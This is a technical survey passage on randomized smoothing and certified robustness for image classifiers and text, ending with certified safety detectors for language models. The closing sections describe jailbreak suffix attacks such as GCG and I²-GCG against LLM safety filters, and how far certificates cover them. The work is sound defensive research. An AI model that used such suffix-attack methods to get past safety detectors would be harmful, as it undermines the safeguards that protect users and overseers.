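Choosing the noise for each image is a compromise. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than per-image noise at every radius up to 1.5 but certified nothing at 2.0. With a fixed σ of 1.0, it certified 24.0% of images at 2.0 but only 47.8% at 0.5. Per-image noise suits a defender who needs some protection at every radius, but it adds about 60% to the running time.

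### Adaptive randomized smoothing

In Sun and colleagues' defense, the input can change only the amount of noise. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) lets the input change much more. Its defense processes a noisy copy of the image, identifies what matters, and then processes the image again.

Their proof goes back to differential privacy, which Lecuyer and colleagues had used for the first smoothing certificates. A single look at the image with noise σ₁ can distinguish the original from an altered image at distance d only as well as one can distinguish two bell curves whose centers are d/σ₁ standard deviations apart. With a second look at noise σ₂, the separations combine like the short sides of a right triangle, so the total separation is

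√( (d/σ₁)² + (d/σ₂)² ).

This formula still holds if the defense uses the result of the first look to design the second. Whatever the first look reveals, the second can add a separation of at most d/σ₂. The two looks together therefore reveal no more than one look with a noise level σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The certified radius is then the same as in ordinary smoothing with noise σ. Two looks with noise of about 0.71 each give the same certificate as one look with noise of 0.5. Defenders can add more looks by adding more terms to the sum, and adapting between looks doesn't reduce the radius.

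Lyu and colleagues applied this to ℓ∞ attacks, where smoothing does poorly on large images. An attacker who shifts all 27,648 values of a 96×96 color image by r moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 166r. The defense uses its first noisy copy to predict a mask, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It multiplies the received image by the mask, adds fresh noise, and gives the classifier a weighted average of the two noisy images. If the mask blacks out three quarters of the image, the attacker's shift moves the rest by only 83r, so the defense can halve the noise in the second copy without weakening the guarantee. The mask doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, because an attacker can put the whole change on pixels that the mask keeps.

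The defense must repeat all of this for every vote. The results below are percentages, and σ is on the scale the paper uses for both methods.

| Test | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0, no attack | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 pasted on 96×96 backgrounds, σ = 1.0, no attack | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Faces (open or closed mouth), σ = 0.5, ℓ∞ radius 0.004 | 45.0 | 79.3 |
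| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, ℓ∞ radius 0.005 | 21.7 | 23.1 |

The large gains come from tasks where most of the image is irrelevant, and Lyu and colleagues designed the background test to be one. The mask helps little with ordinary photographs such as those in ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 tests used 200 images and allowed a failure probability of 5%, fifty times the usual 0.1%.

The radii are also very small. A radius of 0.004 is about one brightness step out of 255, while the usual ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of eight steps. At σ = 1.0 on a 224×224 color image, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 2.5 steps. Certifying one small image took 26 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

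The method is proof that a defense can adapt to its input at test time and still have a certificate. None of the purifiers and model-adaptation methods in Croce and colleagues' study had one. The same accounting can also cover training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the noise added during training with the noise added at test time to certify against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the input.

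### Guided purification with a noise budget

Lyu and colleagues left certified purification to future work. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with a diffusion process that, like GDMP, pulls the picture toward the received image as it removes noise.

The process starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image, the defense shifts this prediction partway toward the received image, and the process adds noise before the next step. The shift uses the attacker's pixels, but the added noise partly hides them, so each step counts as another noisy observation with a known privacy loss. A privacy filter adds up these losses for every pixel and stops the shifts when the total reaches the limit for the chosen σ. The certificate is the same as for a single observation with noise σ.

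Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured the share of 250 ImageNet images that each method classified correctly with a certificate of any size. At σ = 1.5, their guided process reached 46.8%, DensePure 45.6% and Carlini and colleagues' single denoising step 38.4%. The top two differ by three images. At σ = 1.0, the single step was best with 62.0%, against 61.6% for DensePure and 60.4% for the guided process. At high noise, the guided process produces more detailed pictures but can change their content. In the example they give, a blurry dog becomes a detailed cat.

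### What DiffPure would need for a certificate

DiffPure already meets two of the theorem's conditions, because it adds Gaussian noise of a known size to the received image and draws new noise each time. Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), tested it with attacks and reported the accuracy that remained. They did not count votes over thousands of runs, so they had no bound on pA and could not calculate a radius. A defender who ran the same pipeline 10,000 times per image and counted the votes would have denoised smoothing with a slow denoiser.

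The certified radius would probably be too small for the attacks Nie and colleagues considered, which can move a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with σ = 1.0 classified 48.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius zero, but certified correct answers on only 7.3% at a radius of 1.75. DiffPure's accuracy under attack is much higher, at 42% to 56%, but that is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while 7.3% is a lower bound for smoothing. The ℓ2 certificate also covers many changes that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids, which puts smoothing at a disadvantage in this comparison.

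### Too few votes

A defender could get the speed of a purifier by keeping the noise and the denoiser but taking only a few votes, but the certificate would then be very small or missing. With a failure probability of 0.1%, CERTIFY abstains on every image if it has nine votes or fewer, because even a unanimous count can't rule out, at that confidence, that the class's true share of the vote is below half. Ten unanimous votes give a certificate, but at σ = 0.5 its radius is only about 0.0015. A hundred unanimous votes give 0.75, and 10,000 give 1.60. Lee and Kim's improved purifier pools ten runs, so counting those runs as votes could certify almost nothing.

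A single run has weaker protection. In the earlier example, where the right class has 99% of the true vote and σ is 0.5, one run is still right at least 90.8% of the time after a change of length 0.5. But the defender has to know that the share was 99%, which takes thousands of runs on that image. An attacker who can submit the altered image eight times may have up to a 54% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, whereas smoothing with many votes would return the right class nearly every time.

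Some recent methods try to replace the vote count. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then corrects them by conformal calibration, which uses a set of test cases to limit how often the predictions are too optimistic. Such guarantees usually hold on average over images that resemble the calibration set, whereas the bound on a counted vote's failure probability also holds for images an attacker designed.

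*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all values), compared with about 7% for earlier methods with the same type of noise. A radius computed from an approximation covers the real network only if the difference between them is also bounded, so a gain this large calls for checking that bound.

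*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) smooths the internal features of models that read both images and text. With eight noisy copies, it adds only about 0.36 seconds per image. On one model, the full method raised accuracy under M-Attack from 8.2% to 89.8%. This is robust accuracy measured against that attack, so a better attack could lower it.

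## What certification costs in accuracy and compute

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and certifying each prediction takes thousands of runs of the network. The image changes a certificate covers are also small compared with those researchers usually allow in ImageNet attacks.

### Accuracy at each radius

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, for each noise level. A ResNet-50 trained on clean images gets about 76% of ImageNet's test images right but comes with no certificate. The table gives the best smoothed result at each ℓ2 radius. Its last column gives the share of the vote that the right class needs for a certificate of that size, calculated from R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

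| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 97.7% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 99.9% |

Cohen and colleagues' summary lists σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for the radius of 2.0. That can't be right, because 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5 certify a radius of at most 1.91. Only σ = 1.0, the largest of their three noise levels, reaches 2.0, so the table here uses that classifier's figures.

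More noise lowers the share of the vote needed to certify a given radius. A radius of 0.5 requires 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25, but only 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. However, more noise also hides more of the image, and an image the classifier no longer recognizes gets no useful certificate at any radius. At a radius of 0.5, more noise loses more certificates than it gains. A radius of 1.0 requires more noise than σ = 0.25, which can't certify anything beyond about 0.95. A defender who wants some protection at a radius of 3.0 therefore gives up 23 points of clean accuracy compared with σ = 0.25, and 32 points compared with the ordinary network.

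The ordinary network's 76% accuracy drops under attack, though. Cohen and colleagues used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the network's answer, to attack a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was well below the accuracy certified for the smoothed classifiers.

Later training methods recovered part of the lost accuracy. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* trains the smoothed classifier to correctly classify images altered to fool it. MACER needs no attacks and directly trains the network for larger certified radii. By 2022 the best classifiers trained for smoothing certified 57.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 23.4% at 3.0, the latter nearly twice the 2019 figure at that radius.

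*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares several methods at noise level σ = 0.5. A single network trained on noisy images certified 45.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 34.6% at radius 1.0. An ensemble, which averages several networks so that their errors on noisy copies partly cancel, certified 50.1% and 39.6%. The strongest method trained with noise was the asymmetric randomization of 2025, which adds different amounts of noise to different parts of the image. It certified 58.9% and 50.1%. Diffusion denoisers certified more at radius 0.5, 71.1%, but used much larger networks.

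### Running time

CERTIFY ran the network 100,000 times per image. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018, this took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Certifying their 500 ImageNet images took over 15 hours for each noise level.

Faster hardware hasn't removed the problem, because classifiers have grown too. In the 2026 comparison, the standard procedure took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100, a data-center processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's single-board computer, one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds even with a small network.

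A deployed system doesn't have to certify every input. With 100 noisy copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and got 65% right, compared with 67% for the full procedure. It abstained on 12% of the images. Since accuracy fell by only about two points, most of the abstentions were probably on images the classifier would have got wrong.

The certified accuracy that the owner measured beforehand still applies to a system that runs only PREDICT on users' images, because PREDICT almost always returns g's answer or abstains. The owner can therefore certify a sample of test images once and then use 100 runs per image. But users get no certified radius for their own images, and attackers can still force abstentions.

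### How much radius fewer votes buy

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, reran Cohen and colleagues' networks with fewer votes at the same 0.1% failure probability. The table gives the average certified radius over the test images.

| Votes | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
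| 25 | 0.095 | 0.189 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.425 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.663 | 0.430 |
| 10,000 | 0.477 | 0.875 | 0.501 |

Cutting the votes from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the average radius by 13% to 30%, depending on the dataset and the noise. Cutting them to 100 reduces it by about half.

They also derive a rule for this loss. If most images give the right class a large majority, the share of the ideal radius that n votes can certify is roughly

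1 − 1.64 · z/√n,

where z is about 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.1%. This gives 46% for 100 votes, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. Because of the square root, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many votes. The rule predicts a loss of about 12% between 10,000 and 1,000 votes, which fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. The likely reason is that many ImageNet copies vote almost unanimously, and for a unanimous vote the number of votes itself limits the radius.

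Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended smoothing to models that answer questions about images in free text. Smoothing needs a fixed list of classes, so a second model, the judge, labels each answer harmful or harmless, and those labels are the votes. The defender adds noise only to the image and gets a radius within which no change to the image can turn a "harmless" majority into a "harmful" one.

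They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, on requests for harmful content, with Gemma 2 as the judge. With 100 votes, the radius was about half what it was with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. The abstract calls the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples "minimal", which understates the loss of half the radius. But the saving in time is clear. On four A100 processors, up to 50 votes took about 1.6 seconds, as long as a single answer, because the processors can run them all at once. A hundred votes took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. The first 50 votes add no time only while the processors have nothing else to do, and an operator who serves many users at once would have to give up capacity for them.

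The certificate also depends on the judge's errors. The paper proves that the radius is safe if the judge errs less than half the time, but the proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. Suppose that a judge labels 40% of harmful answers harmless and never labels a harmless answer harmful. If 60% of the model's answers are harmful, the judge will still label 64% of all the answers harmless, and the procedure will certify the wrong majority.

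### Stopping when the votes are clear

A defender can save more compute if they only need to know whether an image is safe up to one chosen radius. Besides the method that checks the votes at powers of two, Voráček gives a second method for checking them as they come in, based on an imaginary gambler who bets on every vote.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the chosen radius is 0.5, so the right class needs 84.1% of the vote. The gambler plays at odds that would be fair if the true share were exactly 84.1%. Before each vote, the gambler estimates the share from the votes so far as

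q = (votes for the class + ½) / (all votes + 1)

and splits the whole stake in that proportion. A vote for the class multiplies the stake by q/0.841, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.159. In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever grows to 1,000 times its starting value is at most one in 1,000. So when it does, the defender can reject 84.1% as the true share, with a failure probability of 0.1% however often anyone looked at the votes.

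If every vote goes to the class, the defender can stop after 55 votes and certify the radius. If the votes split evenly, the defender can give up after about 30. A test that fixes the number of votes in advance would need 40 unanimous votes, so checking after every vote requires 15 more.

Voráček compared a betting-based test with an earlier method that tests after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes and divides the failure probability equally among the four tests. On CIFAR-10, the betting-based test needed an average of 531 votes per image to decide whether to certify a radius of 0.5, while the earlier method needed 1,976. At a radius of 2.0, they needed 2,130 and 4,623 votes, respectively.

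The 2026 comparison also ran the gambler's method on ImageNet. It took 24.9 seconds per image, against 123.5 for the full vote, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.6%, against 45.4%. The time saved comes from easy images. Images whose true vote share is close to the required share still need many votes, and the defender learns only whether the chosen radius holds.

### Replacing the votes

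*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. It runs the network once on the clean image and draws its 100,000 votes from a simple distribution fitted to a linear approximation of the network.

The paper's results suggest that these votes differ from the network's actual votes. With a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling found a correct majority for 8.4% of the images. The faster method reports a correct majority for 85.4%, and certifies 81.1% at a radius of 0.5. If the 8.4% and 85.4% come from the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, then at least 77% of the images have a certificate based on a majority that ordinary sampling could not find. The paper's theorem limits the error from the fitted distribution, up to an unspecified constant, but not the error from treating the network as linear. The reported radius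 allows for neither error.

Accelerated Smoothing, another method in the comparison, trains a second network to predict the vote counts. It takes 6.2 seconds per ImageNet image, but preparing its training data took 180 to 190 hours, and the method has no formal guarantee.

Networks built from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input can be certified without votes. If such a network has two classes and the sign of its output f(x) gives the class, the answer can't change within a distance |f(x)| of x, and this guarantee holds with certainty.

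This constraint limits what the network can learn. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that most such networks had at most 32 million parameters and struggled even with small datasets. They prove that a filter applied separately to each channel of an image preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. Their network therefore mixes information across the image by shifting parts of it, and it keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, so that they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, certified accuracy improved by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

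### An ℓ2 radius in brightness steps

Shifting each of an image's d values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε·√d. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, and √150,528 is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of at most 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255, to every value. The table converts other radii to brightness steps out of 255.

| ℓ2 radius | Largest change to every value, ImageNet | Largest change to every value, CIFAR-10 |
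|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 13.8 |

An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so an attacker can't change every value by 0.33 of a step. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could change about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one step each.

The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1. At σ = 1.0, a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies of an image certifies an ℓ2 radius of only about 3.8.

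### Limits in high dimensions

Replacing the Gaussian with another kind of noise doesn't solve this. Suppose that an attacker shifts all d values by ε, and that the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation s to each of them. A base classifier could simply add up all the values of the noisy image. The attack moves this total by d·ε. The noise mostly cancels and moves it by only about s·√d, so the attack shifts the total by ε·√d/s standard deviations. If that is more than Φ⁻¹(pA), a classifier that decides by the total can change its answer. A certificate that uses only the vote shares can't rule out such a classifier, so it needs

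s > ε·√d / Φ⁻¹(pA).

To certify an ℓ∞ radius ε of 4/255 on ImageNet when the top class gets 99% of the vote, randomized smoothing needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation s above 2.6, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Li and colleagues cite general proofs of this limit, including three from 2020. Yang and colleagues showed that it applies to every noise distribution if the certificate uses only the vote shares. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for a large class of noise drawn independently for each value, the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does with Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues showed that the noise on nearly every pixel has to grow in proportion to √d, until it obscures the image.

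These results limit what vote shares can prove. They don't show that a smoothed classifier actually fails at 4/255, and certificates that use more information could prove more. Li and colleagues' method gets more information by sampling from a second noise distribution. If the base classifier never errs on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those with the least noise, the method certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02·σ·√d for large enough images. This gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02·σ whatever the image size, or about 2.5/255 at σ = 0.5. They found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this condition for a significant share of images. But sampling can't prove that a classifier never errs, and in their experiments the certified radius grew with image size only when they used 200,000 to 800,000 votes per image.

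The limits also concern the amount of noise, and a large picture can lose a lot of detail to noise and still be recognizable. If a defender first averages every four-by-four block of a 224×224 image, the attacker can still change each averaged value by at most 4/255, but the image now has only 9,408 values, so the ℓ2 distance is at most 1.52. With 99% of the vote, noise of 0.65 is enough to certify that distance. The classifier then has to recognize a noisy picture 56 pixels square, which is hard but may be possible, so the 2020 results don't rule out a useful ℓ∞ certificate on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are already only 32 pixels square, so a defender can discard much less detail.

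### Smoothing beside adversarial training and purification

The comparison depends heavily on the norm. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, purification and adversarial training both kept about 40% accuracy under attack. The ordinary ℓ2 certificates for smoothing don't cover that budget, so a defender concerned with ℓ∞ perturbations of that size has better evidence for adversarial training, which many people have attacked over several years.

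An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is fairer to smoothing. The runs in the table are those needed for one answer.

| Defense | Accuracy | What the figure is | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | Upper bound, from attacks | 1 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 83.6% | Upper bound, from attacks | 4,700 |
| Carlini and colleagues' denoised smoothing | 65.5% | Lower bound, certified | 200 with 100 votes |

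Better attacks could lower the first two figures but not the third, apart from sampling error in the test. The gap of 13 to 18 points therefore doesn't show that smoothing is less robust. The defenses also use different classifiers, which affects all three figures.

Purification has no clear compute advantage over smoothing. The test-time defenses in Croce and colleagues' study multiplied the running time by 2 to 518, and a smoothed prediction from 100 votes multiplies it by 100, or somewhat more with a denoiser. Adversarial training requires by far the least compute at inference, but it adds compute during training.

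In 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of their 100 ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. DensePure had reached 77.8% and 67.0% in 2022. Recent accuracy figures measured under attack are mostly for CIFAR-10. PurSAMERE's 69.1% at 8/255, from 2026, is one of the highest for a purifier, but it was measured with a BPDA attack.

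## Certificates against edited pixels, words and tokens

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words as it can to pixel brightness, so a defender can instead make many copies of a text, hide most of the words in each at random, classify the copies, and take a vote. An attacker who edits a few words can influence only the copies in which an edited word is visible.

### Randomized ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed this method for images. The attacker may change up to r pixels to any color, so the budget is measured in Hamming distance. For an image with d pixels, the defense works as follows.

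1. Choose k positions at random and blank out all the others.
2. Run a base classifier f, trained on blanked images, on what remains.
3. Repeat with new random positions and return the most common class.

If none of the k visible positions is one the attacker edited, the blanked copy of the altered image is identical to the blanked copy of the original, and f gives the same answer. The chance of this is

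ρ = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. In the worst case, every copy that shows an edit stops voting for the top class A. A's vote share therefore falls by at most 1 − ρ, and the answer can't change if

pA − (1 − ρ) > ½.

If 20 randomly chosen words of a 100-word text are visible, one edited word stays hidden with probability 80/100. Two edited words both stay hidden with probability 80/100 × 79/99, or about 0.64.

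| Edited words | Chance that all of them are hidden | Vote share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | above 70.0% |
| 2 | 63.8% | above 86.2% |
| 3 | 50.8% | above 99.2% |
| 4 | 40.3% | impossible |

Certifying three edits takes about 850 unanimous votes at a failure probability of 0.1%. No number of votes can certify four edits, because most copies show at least one of the edited words. Any certificate of this type that relies on a majority vote requires all the edits to stay hidden in more than half of the copies, so certifying even one edit requires hiding more than half of the text.

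The bound uses only f's vote share, so it holds against every edit in the set, just as the Gaussian smoothing bound holds throughout its ℓ2 ball. It can't be improved without more information about f, because f's output might change whenever its input contains even one edited word.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and 400 ImageNet photographs. They used 10,000 votes per image and a failure probability of 5%. The last column of the table gives the largest number of edited pixels for which at least half of all test images had a correct, certified answer.

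| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, smoothed | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

An image classifier can do surprisingly well when it sees only 2% of a photograph's pixels, because neighboring pixels are mostly redundant. Among the ImageNet images with a correct certificate, the median certificate size was 33 pixels. The formula allows at most 34 when 1,000 pixels are visible, so the share of hidden pixels, rather than the classifier's mistakes, limited most of these certificates.

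The blank symbol matters because it lets the network tell which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi store each brightness value s together with 1 − s and store a blank as two zeros, which distinguishes a hidden pixel from a black one. A competing method from the same year replaced the hidden pixels with random colors, so the classifier had to infer which pixels were real. That method certified a median of 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

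Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which needs only the model's outputs. The median attack had to change 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defense. Apart from sampling error, the true median number of pixels an attacker must change therefore lies between the certified 8 and the 31 this attack needed.

### Patches

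A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they all lie next to each other. Counting edited pixels one by one discards this information, which two later defenses use.

Derandomized smoothing keeps a narrow band of the image visible instead of scattered pixels. On an image 32 pixels wide, a band of 4 columns has 32 possible positions if it may wrap around the edge. A square patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. The defender runs the classifier on all 32 bands and counts the votes, so there is no sampling and no failure probability. The patch can switch at most 8 votes from the leading class to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe wherever the attacker puts the patch.

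PatchCleanser works the other way around and hides only a small part of the image. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The defense then masks twice:

1. It classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority's and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all the answers for one such mask agree with its first answer, it returns that answer.
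3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee holds for any image whose patch-free version the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. Let M be a mask that covers the patch. The classifier is then right under M, whatever second mask the defense adds. If the classifier gives the same answer under every first mask, that answer is right, because M is one of those masks. If the answers differ, any first mask that gives a wrong answer fails the second round, because adding M as the second mask restores the right answer. If the majority answer is wrong, M is among the dissenting masks and passes the second round.

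With 36 masks, a tester has to check 666 masked images to certify one picture, but in deployment the defense often needs to run the classifier on only the first 36. The classifier sees most of the image, so it loses less accuracy than one that sees only a narrow band. However, the defender must fix the largest patch size and the number of patches in advance.

### Synonyms, masks and deletions in text

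The early certificates for text differ mainly in the edits they allow. SAFER (2020) starts with a list of synonyms for each word, replaces words at random with others from a similar list, and takes a vote of the classifier's predictions. A word and its synonym have largely the same neighbors, so the random copies of the original sentence overlap with those of the altered one. The certificate can cover a sentence even if the attacker replaces every word, as long as each replacement comes from the list. It doesn't cover misspellings or unlisted synonyms.

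RanMASK (2021) transfers randomized ablation to text by replacing random words with a mask symbol. It needs no list of allowed substitutions, because the mask hides whatever word the attacker chose. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) also lets the attacker replace up to a set share of the words with any others, but has the language model fill in the masked words before it classifies the sentence. The proof still holds because the model fills the gaps using only the masked text, just as it holds for a denoiser that receives only the noisy image.

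None of these handles an inserted word well, because the insertion shifts every later word by one position. RS-Del (2023) solves this by deleting random parts of the sequence and closing the gaps. When the deletion removes everything the attacker inserted, the remaining text could equally have come from the original, because nothing in it shows where the gaps were. If the defender deletes each token with probability 0.9, five edited tokens all disappear 59% of the time, so certifying against five edits requires the top class to win more than 91% of the vote. At this deletion rate, a majority vote can certify against at most six edits. The same bound holds for any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements.

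### A safety detector with a very low threshold

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to label a request harmful or safe. The certificate covers this label but not what the main model writes if a request gets through.

Their proof finds the worst-case detector by solving a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy of the prompt has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the altered one. The worst detector must label copies "harmful" until their probabilities under the original add up to pA, while keeping their total probability under the altered prompt as small as possible. It does this by taking copies in order of the ratio between the two probabilities, starting with those most likely under the original relative to the altered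 prompt. Applied to Gaussian noise, the same procedure recovers Cohen and colleagues' half-space.

For text, each token (a word or piece of a word) is masked independently with probability β. After r edits, the share of "harmful" votes is at least

pA − (1 − β^r),

which is the ablation bound with β^r as the chance that all the edits are hidden. Chen and colleagues also analyze noise that swaps tokens for random ones. At the same vote share its certificate is at least as large, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens the two are almost equal.

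In their main test β is only 0.1, so a typical copy shows 90% of the prompt. By the rule above, a majority vote could not certify a single edit. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the threshold, so that their smoothed detector calls a prompt harmful if as few as 0.0046% of the noisy copies trigger the label. Four edits are all hidden in 0.01% of the copies, which is still above the threshold, but five are all hidden in only 0.001%. Masking at this rate can therefore certify at most four edits, even when the vote on the original prompt is unanimous.

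With random swaps, the average certified size on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, was 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o, 1.54 with Llama-3-8B and 1.02 with Vicuna-7B. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request might stop being harmful. A larger certificate for these short requests would partly cover prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful.

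The guarantee holds against every replacement within the certified size, with 99% confidence for each prompt. The drawback is a strict threshold: the detector blocks an ordinary request unless it triggers fewer than 46 false alarms per million noisy copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they say this is not an independent estimate of how often the detector would block ordinary users. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50% in six representative settings, the average certified size fell to zero.

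The low threshold also requires a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies per prompt to compute the certificates. A detector in daily use could stop early on most harmful prompts, since it needs only enough flagged copies to pass the threshold. But for a harmless prompt, even if no copies are flagged, a defender needs about 100,000 of them to conclude with 99% confidence that the flagged share is below 0.0046%. Using fewer copies would make the detector faster, but it could then miss attacked prompts whose flagged share is close to the threshold.

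### Certified suffixes

Many attacks leave the request unchanged and append a string of tokens. Chen and colleagues model this by adding 20 repetitions of a padding string to each prompt and applying noise to everything after the first 10 tokens, where the attacker may replace tokens. With β at 0.25 and the Llama-3-8B detector, the average certified size was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random swaps.

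These figures count replaced tokens inside the padded region. They don't mean that the detector withstands every six-token suffix, and the attacks in the same paper use 20-token suffixes. With masking at 0.25 and the same threshold, a million votes can certify at most seven edits.

Higher noise raises the certified size. At β = 0.5 masking certified 12.35 tokens on average, and at β = 1 the certified size is infinite because the detector reads only the first ten tokens of every prompt. No suffix can fool it, but it also misses a harmful request that begins at the eleventh token.

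Chen and colleagues also attacked the same kinds of defense with I²-GCG, which searches for the 20 suffix tokens that make the whole defended system comply. Four defenses that use no randomness kept only 0% to 2% robust accuracy on three models, while random masking and random swaps kept 80% to 88%. Chen and colleagues warn against trusting the high figures, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to turn a harmful question into a request for a refusal, and the randomness may have made the search harder. The certificate doesn't cover 20 edits, so it can't show whether the defenses are robust to this attack.

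### The 14.6-token claim

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger certificates. Their method, stratified ablation, hides a random part of the user's text but always keeps the system prompt and chat template, which the attacker can't edit. It hides a token by blocking the model's attention to it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. They also fine-tune Llama-3-8B on partly hidden prompts, since an ordinary model handles them badly. With 70% of the user's tokens visible and 100,000 votes, they report an average certified size of 14.6 tokens against the GCG attack.

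The quick test rules this out because a single edited token appears in 70% of the copies, so the attacker can influence most of the vote.

The error is in the theorem. For a top class with share pA and a runner-up with share pB, the theorem as printed asks for

pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ,

but the proof below it arrives at

pA − pB > 2 − 2ρ.

With 70% of the tokens visible and one edit, ρ is 0.3. The printed condition then requires a lead of more than 0.4, which is easy to reach, but the proved condition requires more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

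A counterexample shows that the printed theorem is false. Suppose the base model answers "safe" if it sees a particular trigger word and "harmful" otherwise. On a harmful prompt without the trigger, all the votes are "harmful", the lead is 1, and the theorem certifies the answer against one edit. The attacker then swaps one token for the trigger word. The trigger is visible in 70% of the copies, which now vote "safe", so the answer flips.

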